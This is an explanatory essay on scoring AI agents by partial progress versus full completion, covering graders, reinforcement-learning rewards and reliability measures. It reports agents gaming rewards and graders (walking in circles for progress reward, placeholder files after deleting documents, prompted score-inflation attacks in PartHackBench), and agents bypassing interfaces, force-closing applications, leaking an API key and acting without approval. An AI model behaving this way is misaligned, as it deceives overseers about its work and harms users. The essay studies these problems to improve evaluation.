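To test a stage separately, researchers have to start the agent partway through a task, with the earlier work already done correctly. This removes the agent's own earlier mistakes, but it usually changes other conditions too. The agent has less history to read, often gets a fresh allowance of steps, and may learn the next stage from the instructions. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting all these conditions because each one changes what the residual measures.

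A clean start can also remove the hard part of the task. Suppose a developer tests the last stage of the expense claim from a form that already holds the corrected amount. The agent only has to press the submit button, so it passes nearly every time. In a whole run, it fails because it doesn't check the inbox again, a step that none of the separate tests covered. The residual would be positive because the tests left out a stage.

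*LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated scientific instruments. Each task stays within one application but requires a long sequence of screen actions. GPT-5.5 tried each subtask twice from a clean checkpoint, with all earlier steps correctly completed, and then attempted each whole procedure ten times. It passed an average of 72.6% of the subtasks and completed 26.3% of the whole runs. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to "severe error accumulation", but the completion rate is higher than the subtask results would predict. The average procedure has 12 subtasks, and if each had an independent 72.6% chance of success, the agent would complete only about 2% of runs.

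The agent completed whole runs on three of the eight instruments. From the number of subtasks it passed on each, one can work out the highest completion rate the product rule could predict:

| Instrument | Subtask attempts passed | Highest prediction | Whole runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-dispersive spectroscopy | 16 of 16 | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe tomography | 22 of 24 | 25% | 80% |
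| X-ray diffraction | 10 of 16 | 1.6% | 60% |

Only the first instrument's results fit the idea that whole runs are harder than their parts. On the other two, the agent did far better in whole runs than its separate tests predicted. Two attempts per subtask is a very small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the X-ray result. Completing 60% of whole runs would require passing about 94% of subtasks, or 15 of the 16 attempts. A clean checkpoint therefore isn't always an easier place to start. Starting in the middle of a procedure it hadn't carried out may have confused the agent, or the agent may have corrected mistakes in whole runs that counted as failures in the separate tests.

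Whole runs can also be harder for reasons other than earlier mistakes. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that agents passed some stages less often when they had to build the whole pipeline. The researchers graded three of those stages without using the output of earlier ones, so earlier errors couldn't explain the drop in those three. The agents may have given each stage less attention when they had several to complete.

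A study of phone agents, *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025), found that every agent it tested did better when researchers divided the instruction into ideal subtasks, so the agents didn't have to plan the work. But the researchers also supplied the information each subtask needed from earlier ones, so the agents didn't have to remember what they had found. The improvement could come from either change or both.

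Starting states can also be messy. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives coding agents another agent's unfinished work, which may include installed software and running processes as well as code. This is closer to the middle of a real task than a clean start is, although the agent has to understand changes it didn't make.

None of the multi-app benchmarks discussed here combines results from separately tested stages into a prediction and compares it with whole runs. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) comes closest to providing one of the two sets of pass rates needed. For workflows with three subtasks, some of which run across several systems, it reports the share of tasks in which everything is still correct after each subtask. In one group of workflows, this share was 22.3% after the third subtask. Dividing each share by the one before it gives the whole-run pass rates, $r_i$, but the pass rates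 from separate tests, $q_i$, are missing.

A developer could collect both for the expense claim by saving the agent's state after each stage of a whole run. The agent would then attempt the next stage from each saved state where all checks so far had passed, several times with its full history and several times with only a short summary of the work done. If it did better with the summary, the long history would be part of the problem. If it did equally badly with both, the developer could repeat the stage from a clean copy of the files and forms to see whether the checks had missed a mistake the agent left behind.

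## When an agent gets credit for progress that is not there

A developer who restarts an agent from a saved state needs the checks to describe that state correctly. A partial score can be too high because the work is no longer there when the run ends, or because the agent never did it. In the expense claim, this could happen in at least four ways:

- The agent attaches the receipt, then reloads the form and loses the attachment. A grader that keeps the best state so far, as *AgentBoard* does, still gives credit for it.
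- The agent enters the wrong amount and a colleague corrects it. A final-state check passes, although the agent got the amount wrong.
- The agent opens all four applications and does nothing in them, but passes an easy checkpoint for each.
- The agent attaches a blank image that has the receipt's file name. A check that looks only for the file name accepts the look-alike.

Real agents do produce results that only look like progress. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, describes a run in which the agent had to extract invoice data from a set of documents. The agent accidentally deleted the documents, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the invoice table by hand. The run scored zero, but a checkpoint that only required the files to exist would have passed.

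An agent can get unearned credit without trying to cheat. In an example from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one, and still received credit. The error was in the grader, and nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting it.

### Comparing runs with the same result

One run may score higher than another because it got further or because the grader made a mistake. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) separates these possibilities by comparing runs that end with exactly the same progress.

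Their tasks take place in a small simulated database, where an agent can create, change, delete and restore records. Each task has three to five goal conditions. An honest run stops partway, with between a quarter and three quarters of the conditions met. An attacker then tries to write another run that scores higher without getting further. A separate program replays both runs and makes two lists for each:

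1. The conditions that hold at the end.
2. The conditions that hold and count as the agent's work, because the agent made the latest relevant change.

A pair enters the test only if both lists match, condition by condition. The graders never see the result of this comparison. If $f$ is a grader's score, $A$ the attacker's run and $H$ the honest run, score inflation is

$$\Delta = f(A) - f(H)$$

Suppose the expense claim has three conditions: the amount is correct, the receipt is attached and the claim is submitted. In the honest run, the agent enters the correct amount, attaches the receipt and stops. In the attacker's run, the agent does the same, then submits the claim and withdraws it. Both runs end with two of the three conditions met, so final-state scoring gives each 0.67. Best-state scoring gives the honest run 0.67 but the attacker's run 1, which inflates the attacker's score by 0.33.

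Yang and colleagues also test whether a score falls when progress is lost. They take an honest run and add a rollback, an action that makes at least one of the met conditions false again. The grader detects the rollback if it gives the longer run a lower score than the original.

### What PartHackBench found

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the attacks with information about how the grader worked. It had three attempts at each of 18 tasks that the researchers had set aside. Of the 54 attempts, 37 followed the rules, and these produced matched pairs for 15 tasks. The three tasks without a pair were among the four with the most honest progress, where progress has the least room to rise before falling back.

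The table shows results for these attacks on best-state scoring and for further attacks on each model judge. The error column gives the average difference between the score and the true share of conditions met in the honest runs.

| Scoring method | Error on honest runs | Inflation, attacks on best-state scoring | Inflation, attacks on this method | Rollbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best state so far | 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
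| DeepSeek judge | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.069 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini judge | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 12 of 14 |
| Final state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |
| All or nothing | 0.540 | 0 | – | – |

Best-state scoring gave the attacker's run at least 0.25 more than the honest run in ten of the 15 pairs, and scored the two runs equally in the other five. It detected no rollbacks, because its score never falls. On average, the runs with rollbacks kept about 0.50 in credit that their final states no longer supported.

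The exact average of 0.252 is doubtful. One task has four conditions and a fixed goal, so its best-state score can change only in steps of 0.25, but its published inflation is 0.40. Most of the other nonzero values don't fit their tasks either. The direction of the result still holds, because best-state scoring must give extra credit to any run whose score temporarily rose above its final value.

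The DeepSeek judge had the list of goal conditions, while the Gemini judge wrote its own checklist from the task instructions. Attacks aimed at best-state scoring did little to inflate either judge's scores, and the DeepSeek judge's average inflation of 0.022 came entirely from one task, which it overscored by 0.33. When the attacker targeted the judges instead, inflation roughly tripled for both. It was still far lower than for best-state scoring, but the attacker had only three attempts per task and might have done better with more.

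The zero for final-state scoring follows from the design. Both runs in each pair end with the same conditions met, and this method checks exactly those conditions, so it must give them the same score. On a real benchmark, a final-state check can still accept a wrong end state that resembles a correct one. *OSWORLD 2.0* tries to prevent this for its model judges by testing their prompts on such states.

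The matched pairs also can't show what happens when someone else does the work. If the agent enters the amount in one run and a colleague enters it in the other, the lists of the agent's own work differ and the pair is excluded, even though final-state scoring would give both runs full credit for the amount. Only four of the 18 tasks were designed to test who did the work, and accounting for this did not change the main results.

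The environment is small and deterministic, with no network, random failures or simultaneous users. Every attack was prompted, so the results show what a model can do when it tries to inflate a score, not how often agents do so unprompted. The rollback results are probably more relevant to ordinary benchmark runs, since an agent can easily undo its own work by accident.

### What all-or-nothing scoring loses

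All-or-nothing scoring also showed no inflation, but its error of 0.540 was by far the largest. None of the honest runs finished its task, so they all scored zero, and 0.540 is the average share of conditions they had met. A grader that gave every run zero would have had the same results on both measures.

Resistance to inflation is therefore of little use on its own. In this environment, final-state scoring avoids the trade-off because the database records everything that counts as progress. Office tasks are harder to score because credit for a lookup has to come from the action history, which also contains results that the agent later undid.

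A sensible compromise is to decide separately for each checkpoint whether its result has to last. The check for the receipt should read the final state, because the receipt should still be attached at the end. The bank lookup only needs to happen once, so its check can read the history. Yang and colleagues recommend something similar, reserving model judges for ambiguous evidence.

### When the score becomes a training reward

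A flawed checkpoint makes a benchmark score misleading, but it can do more damage in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward. If the agent happens to find a way to earn reward without doing the work, training can make it do so regularly. This is called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

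Developers use partial rewards despite this risk because an agent often learns nothing when it is rewarded only for full completion. A common training method generates several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero, so none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when intermediate rewards are safe to add. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be a number for how promising a state $s$ is, such as the share of checkpoints it passes. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

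$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on the starting state, so the extra rewards can't change which policy (way of choosing actions) is best. Other forms of intermediate reward don't have this guarantee.

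With no discount, an agent earns 1/6 for attaching the receipt and loses 1/6 for removing it, so repeating the two steps gains nothing. Without the penalty, the agent could collect 1/6 each time it attached the receipt. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an early example from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles to collect its progress rewards.

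Small changes to the formula can again let an agent gain reward by repeatedly attaching and removing the receipt. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) deliberately leaves out the discount on the next state and uses $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If the agent still discounts later rewards, the penalty for removing the receipt counts for slightly less than the reward for attaching it, because it comes one step later. The agent gains $(1-\gamma)/6$ per cycle, which is tiny but can add up over many cycles.

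The requirement about final states has a bigger effect. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee for runs of limited length holds only if the potential is zero at the end. An agent that passes five of six checkpoints and stops would then lose all 5/6 in its last step. The intermediate rewards can guide its learning, but its total reward for an unfinished claim is the same as for one it never started.

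### Keeping some credit for unfinished work

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, deliberately let agents keep some of this credit. They trained language models on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications in which tasks can run across several of them. After every turn, their software reruns the task's final checks. The agent gains reward when more checks pass and loses it when fewer do, and checks that already passed at the start don't count. The total reward for a run is

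$$\text{reward} = R + 0.5\,\Phi_T$$

Here $R$ is 1 for full completion and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_T$ is the share of checks that pass at the end. A finished task earns 1.5 and an unfinished one less than 0.5, so the best policy is still to finish every task that can be finished.

That guarantee covers only the best policy. Suppose one agent completes a quarter of its expense claims and meets none of the conditions on the rest, while another always meets five of the six conditions. Their average rewards are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.417. The second agent gets more reward without completing a single claim, so training could favour it for a while, or permanently if it never discovers how to finish.

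In the experiments, the danger of crediting false progress didn't outweigh the benefits. When rewarded for partial progress, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% under the best method that rewarded only completion. For a model with 35 billion parameters, the figures were nearly equal, at 78.7% and 78.5%. Larger models fail less often, so they have less to learn from the differences between failed attempts.

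The timing of the reward also mattered. When Ma, Zhu and colleagues added the final progress to a run's total reward without crediting the turns that produced it, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 65.4% of tasks, slightly below the 66.3% it reached with the same training method and no progress reward. Replacing a completion reward with a benchmark's partial score may therefore achieve little.

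### Learning milestones from successful runs

Agents can also learn from milestones written by a language model. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a successful phone run and lists its important steps, such as clicking the search button. It revises the list when the agent finds a better route. During training, a program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and gives credit if the two are similar enough in meaning.

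In a successful run, the method gives the extra reward only to steps that match a milestone, so redundant actions get none. In a failed run, it gives every step a reward equal to the share of milestones the run reached, and adds a bonus for steps that matched one. The method reduces the weight on milestones as training goes on, instead of using potential-based shaping, so that full completion matters more and more.

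On the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 44.0% after this training, compared with 39.7% when trained only on completion and 32.8% without training. The gain over completion-only training is about five tasks. Zheng and colleagues stress the hard tasks, where success rose from 14.3% without training to 19.0%, but that is a difference of one task.

A step can appear in successful runs without contributing to success. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and looked for milestones in successful runs and "traps" in failed ones. When all milestones and traps counted equally, the agent succeeded on 73.8% of tasks, no better than the 74.8% of an earlier method without milestones. The success rate rose to 78.6% when they gave more weight to milestones that reliably preceded success and compared each step with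 the alternatives from the same state.

Qian and colleagues ignore any decrease in closeness to a milestone, so an agent isn't directly penalized for moving away from one. They acknowledge that their rule lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Their good results show that such rules can work in practice, but an agent trained for longer might learn to approach the same milestone repeatedly.

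### Agents that collected credit without finishing

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for a simple grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it a high total reward, but it reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

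The problem was this particular reward, since other partial rewards helped in the game. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time when rewarded only for reaching the goal, and 100% of the time with partial rewards that people had designed. The game is far simpler than an office task, but it would be easy to make the same mistake in office tasks, for example by rewarding an agent for each email it opens.

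Partial credit can also keep an agent from learning to finish a task, even when every check is accurate. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the model could learn only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward.

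The cause is that training reinforces common responses more often than rare ones. In a simplified version of their analysis, the push towards a response is

$$\text{push} = \text{probability of the response} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

Suppose the model meets only the easy constraint in 60% of its responses, both constraints in 1%, and neither in the rest. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.31. Half-correct responses score 0.19 above this average, and fully correct ones score 0.69 above it. Multiplying by how often each occurs gives a push of 0.6 × 0.19, or about 0.11, towards half-correct responses and 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, towards fully correct ones. The model therefore mostly learns to write half-correct responses. With all-or-nothing rewards, half-correct responses score below the average, so training makes them less likely.

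The best reward depends on how often the agent already succeeds, so this result need not conflict with the gains on AppWorld. An agent that finishes some tasks can learn what to repeat from all-or-nothing rewards, but one that almost never finishes learns nothing from them. Shang and colleagues cite evidence that such an agent does better if training starts with partial rewards and then switches to all-or-nothing ones. They also found exceptions in which the model learned both constraints quickly from partial rewards, even though one was much easier and all-or-nothing rewards had failed.

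### Protecting a training reward

One protection is to reward intermediate steps only when the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) applies this rule to tool use when training a model to judge long answers using search tools. The model searched too much when its tool use was rewarded regardless of whether its judgement was correct, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

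Developers can also prevent the agent from producing the evidence for its own checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit when a program prints messages such as "loaded data". An agent could learn to print the message without loading anything, so a separate copy of the model inserts the messages into the agent's code. An agent might also rerun a test command just to look persistent, so *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds checks that can reduce the reward but never increase it.

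Removing bad tasks before training avoids some of these problems. *T1* (2026) rewards an agent for the number of tests it passes, but first rejects tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts or tests too weak to confirm that the work was done. This filtering has to happen before training, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find shortcuts that a reviewer would see only occasionally in benchmark runs.

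During training, a developer can watch for high partial rewards combined with few completed tasks. Wang and colleagues use a warning that appears when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It flagged the agent that walked in circles, but it also produced false alarms. In a related grid game, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the warning, although this result comes from only three training runs. An agent making real progress can also earn a lot of partial credit before it completes its first task, so the developer has to read some of the runs before changing the reward.

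## What a partial score says about reliability in use

An employee who hands all their expense claims to an agent needs it to be reliable, meaning it finishes the same task correctly every time and makes no unwanted changes. A partial score measures neither. An agent that files five out of six claims perfectly and never starts the sixth has an average partial score of 0.83, and so does an agent that scores 0.83 on every claim because it always submits the old amount. If either agent also deletes an email, its score stays the same unless a checkpoint covers that email.

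Some definitions of reliability are broader. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions from safety-critical engineering: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the consequences of failure are). It argues that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for systems that act on the outside world, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

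### Repeating the same task

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Researchers describe this with three measures:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If success means full completion, this is the completion rate.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent has tried a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the usual estimates are

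$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Both formulas cover every way of picking $k$ of the $n$ recorded attempts. The first gives the share of picks in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the second gives the share in which every attempt succeeds. *WRIT* (2026) credits pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues.

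Suppose an agent files the same expense claim ten times, each time from a fresh start, and gets it right eight times:

| Attempts (*k*) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% |

*AgentWorld* (2026) uses the last row as an example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too pessimistic, because if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. With only ten attempts, the estimate for eight in a row jumps from 2.2% to 20% to 100% as the number of successes goes from eight to nine to ten. The estimate is right on average but very rough for a single task, so it is useful only when researchers average it over many tasks.

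An agent's average pass^k also depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 17%, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. Both complete 80% of their runs, but the second is much easier to work with because an employee can learn which claims to give it.

*Bank-World* (2026) found both patterns when three models tried 25 banking tasks eight times each. Opus completed six tasks every time, Grok completed one and Gemini completed none. But Opus also failed eight tasks every time, which gave it the lowest pass@8 (68%, compared with 80% for Grok and 76% for Gemini).

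*Bank-World* points out that pass^k predicts future runs only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. These assumptions can easily fail with real claims. If the portal changes its form, for example, the agent may fail every claim that week, however consistent it was before.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a much larger test, ThinkingBox-Bench (August 2026). It has 507 tasks from five fictional organisations, including a retailer, a travel company and a bank. Twelve models each tried every task 20 times, always starting from the same records.

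In one task, a guest wants a quiet hotel room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. The run passes if the complete final records match the expected ones and the agent has told the guest that the room depends on availability. It fails if the agent says it added the request without doing so, or if it makes an unwanted change to those records.

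GPT-5.4 had the best single-attempt result, completing 65.36% of its runs. Over 20 attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 91.12% of the tasks but every time on only 25.25%. It always completed 128 tasks, never completed 45, and had mixed results on the other 334, where its average success rate works out to about 61%. So for about two thirds of the tasks, a user who saw one successful run would have had little reason to trust that the next would succeed.

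Two models with nearly the same completion rate can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 37.91% of its runs and Kimi-K2.6 completed 37.66%. Kimi completed 84.22% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70.02% for Opus, but Opus completed 13.81% of the tasks every time (about 70 tasks) and Kimi only 3.16% (about 16).

Some newer models are more consistent than GPT-5.4. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports later results on the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20 (the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs), at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 22.00%, and Kimi-K3, at 17.60%, were no more consistent than GPT-5.4. If the two sets of results are comparable, Astra completed fewer runs than GPT-5.4 but nearly twice as many tasks without failure.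 Most employers would probably prefer Astra's results, as long as they could tell in advance which tasks it does well.

### Taking the best of several attempts

A partial score can hide inconsistency too, depending on how researchers combine repeated runs. Chong and colleagues give each run a progress score, the share of subgoals it met, and then keep only the best run for each task:

$$\text{MaxProgressRate@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \max(\text{progress in run } 1, \dots, \text{progress in run } k)$$

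An agent's best score so far can only rise or stay the same as it makes more attempts. Suppose an agent tries to file an expense claim four times and passes three, five, two and then six of the six checkpoints. Its best score goes from 0.50 to 0.83, stays there on the third attempt, and reaches 1 on the fourth. Its average score is 0.67, and it completes the claim only once.

The same thing happened in their tests on a small set of easy airline tasks. Over 20 attempts with a simulated expert user, Mistral Large met an average of 65% of the subgoals, but its best-of-20 score was 100%. When they graded the model on the same tasks with the original benchmark's method, it didn't complete any task in all 20 attempts. The two methods use different graders and simulated users, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the 65% and 100% scores come from the same set of runs.

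Chong and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best run overlooks consistency, and they examine the variation between runs separately. The best run still shows what an agent can do, which can help a developer decide what to work on. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly points out that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions the agent can find, but not consistently. It adds that pass@k doesn't predict how well the agent would do after more training.

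For an employee, a best-of-four score is useful only if someone can identify the correct attempt and the other three have no lasting effects. A benchmark resets its records between attempts, but four attempts in a real portal would leave four claims for the same hotel.

### When part of a task is worse than none

Suppose the expense claim takes 20 minutes to file by hand. The table compares three ways an agent's run could end, with invented but plausible times for the work that remains:

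| How the run ends | Checkpoints passed | What the employee still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never starts | 0 of 6 | File the claim (20 minutes) |
| The agent saves a correct draft and says that it hasn't submitted it | 4 of 6 | Submit the draft and message the manager (2 minutes) |
| The agent submits the old amount and tells the manager it is done | 5 of 6 | Withdraw the claim, explain the mistake and file again (35 minutes) |

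The run with the highest partial score leaves the employee with the most work, which takes 35 minutes if somebody notices the mistake. If nobody does, the employee is paid the wrong amount.

How much a partial result is worth depends on the task:

- **Some tasks have parts that are useful alone.** If an agent has to schedule six unrelated meetings and schedules five, the user has five meetings. A partial score of 0.83 describes this fairly well.
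- **Some tasks can be finished by a person.** A correct draft saves the employee most of the work, provided that the agent makes clear what is missing.
- **Some tasks must be done whole or not at all.** If an agent changes the dates of a hotel stay by cancelling the old booking and then fails to make a new one, the traveller has no room.

A person can easily take over an expense claim until the agent submits it. After that, a wrong claim is worse than no claim, so an agent that isn't sure of the amount should stop just before submitting, even though this lowers its partial score.

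In Microsoft's analysis of failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench, an average of 12.1% made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record, and 2.5% never attempted the required change. Most of the rest ran into a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover. All of these count as failures, but a wrong change will usually take longer to fix than a missing one.

A person can also limit the damage only if they have time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 54 of 60 incidents, users could intervene only late or not at all. In some, the agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. Something went wrong in every incident studied, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

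### How much work a failed run leaves

Few studies seem to directly measure how long people take to repair or finish an agent's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The comparison leaves out the time people would spend on the agents' failures.

In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks they had done with agents. A person helped to resolve 76.0% of these difficulties, and the agent recovered alone in 23.0%. People usually helped by explaining the requirements, diagnosing the problem or suggesting another method. They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. This suggests that unfinished work is often worth continuing, but the figures don't measure how long the help took, so a one-line clarification counts the same as an hour of diagnosis.

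*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes repair in a mathematical model of when workers should delegate. The factor κ (kappa) is the cost of correcting an AI error as a share of the cost of doing the whole task by hand. At κ = 1, the worker has to start again, and at lower values they can reuse some of the AI's work. In the example above, κ is 0.1 for the saved draft but 1.75 for the claim submitted with the old amount. The model excludes cases like that claim because it limits κ to values between 0 and 1.

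A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If an employee spends $v$ minutes checking each claim, the agent completes a share $C$ of them, and each failure takes $r$ minutes to repair, the average time per claim is

$$v + (1-C)\,r$$

Suppose checking takes three minutes and the agent completes 42% of claims, about the rate of Claude Fable 5.1 on *OSWORLD 2.0*. If every failure is a submitted claim with a wrong amount, the employee spends an average of 3 + 0.58 × 35, or about 23 minutes, per claim, which is longer than filing by hand. If every failure is a correct draft, the average is about four minutes. Both agents have the same completion rate, but the one that submits wrong amounts has the higher partial score.

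Having another agent do some of the repairs is also unreliable. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether agents could recover from an error partway through a task. GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 model calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, counting calls made in failed attempts. Even when the test software had already corrected the error, agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

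Failed runs can also use more input tokens than completed ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tested one software task, the median failed run used 181,806, more than twice as many as the median completed run.

### Side effects that the score leaves out

An agent can finish a task and still do damage. *OSWORLD 2.0* has eight safety checks, which it applies to some of its tasks. They look for:

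- exposed passwords or keys
- excessive use of disk space
- damaged or deleted documents
- users added to high-risk permission groups
- unsafe programs left running
- attempts to get around an application's sandbox, which limits what it can access
- changes to the settings that control administrator rights
- screen-access permissions left too open

These checks are separate from the checkpoints, so a side effect may not change the task score. In one run, the agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, but the project included a file with an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service. In another, the agent saw that only about 398 MB of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

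The researchers also looked for risky behaviour in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of them, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or force-closing an application. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface on 45 of 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 27, although GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score.

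A bypass doesn't always harm the user. Calling a website's hidden function, for example, may produce the same booking as clicking the button, so the counts are better evidence that agents take risks than that they cause damage. The leaked key is different because anyone who can read the project can use it, even if the agent did the rest of the task perfectly.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) show in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that scoring by full completion has a similar weakness. Web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while failing. In agents' logs, the researchers also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. A partial score may even favour the more harmful of two failures if that agent got further before doing the damage.

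### Combining completion, safety and robustness

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, try to include all of this in a single score. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, including office workflows that run across several services, and scores each run as

$$\text{score} = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness})$$

Completion is a weighted partial score, and safety works as a gate. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from temporary faults that the researchers introduce into its tools. If three kinds of tool fail and the agent later gets two of them to work, its robustness is 2/3. If nothing fails, its robustness is 1.

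Each agent attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three attempts, at 70.4%. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75, so this isn't the share of tasks fully completed three times in a row. The main tests included no deliberate faults, and an agent that met no faults got the full 0.2 for robustness, so it needed a completion score of only about 0.69 to pass. Under these rules, the expense claim with the old amount would score 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2, or 0.87, and pass, unless the task's author had made the amount a safety condition or given it more weight.

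Their experiment with faults, which made up to 60% of calls to the simulated services fail or respond slowly, is more informative about reliability. Across three models, the share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Opus 4.6 held up best, falling from 70.8% to 56.5% on the general tasks. Some of this fall may come from the scoring formula, because an agent loses robustness points for any tool it doesn't recover, even if it completes the task another way. Still, a developer who tests an agent only when every service works will probably overestimate how consistent it is.

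Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model judge could find safety violations by reading a record of the run. The judge had the full conversation, every tool call and the grader's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 violations that the benchmark's own checks had found. People who reviewed those 12 cases without knowing which method had flagged them agreed with the benchmark on all 12. A report that no side effects occurred is therefore weak evidence if only a model judge checked the run.

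### Which figure to publish

Developers who favour partial scores as the headline figure can argue that these scores show progress in weak systems. *ClawMark* (2026) tests agents on 100 office tasks that last from two to six simulated working days, with new emails and changed records between days. Kimi K2.5 completed none of the tasks but had a partial score of 56.0 out of 100. With only the completion rate, a developer couldn't tell whether a new version of that agent was getting closer to completing a task.

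Full completion measures whether an agent finished the job, which is what an employer would want to know. An agent that does most of an insurance claim but misses a changed record hasn't done the job. *ClawMark* calls full completion the "deployment-relevant" question, and its results show that the partial score can mislead on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest partial score, 75.8, but completed only 14 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.6 and completed 20.

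*ClawMark* always reports both the partial score and full completion. It ranks agents by partial score because the tasks have between 6 and 29 checks, and a single fragile check can change an all-or-nothing result. Full completion shows whether the agent did everything a coworker was asked to do.

That seems the right policy for a benchmark, although the completion rate should come first for readers deciding whether to use an agent. Neither figure measures how consistently an agent performs across repeated runs. *ClawMark* ran each model only once, so the six-task difference between Opus and Sonnet could be luck, and nobody can tell whether Opus would complete the same 20 tasks again.

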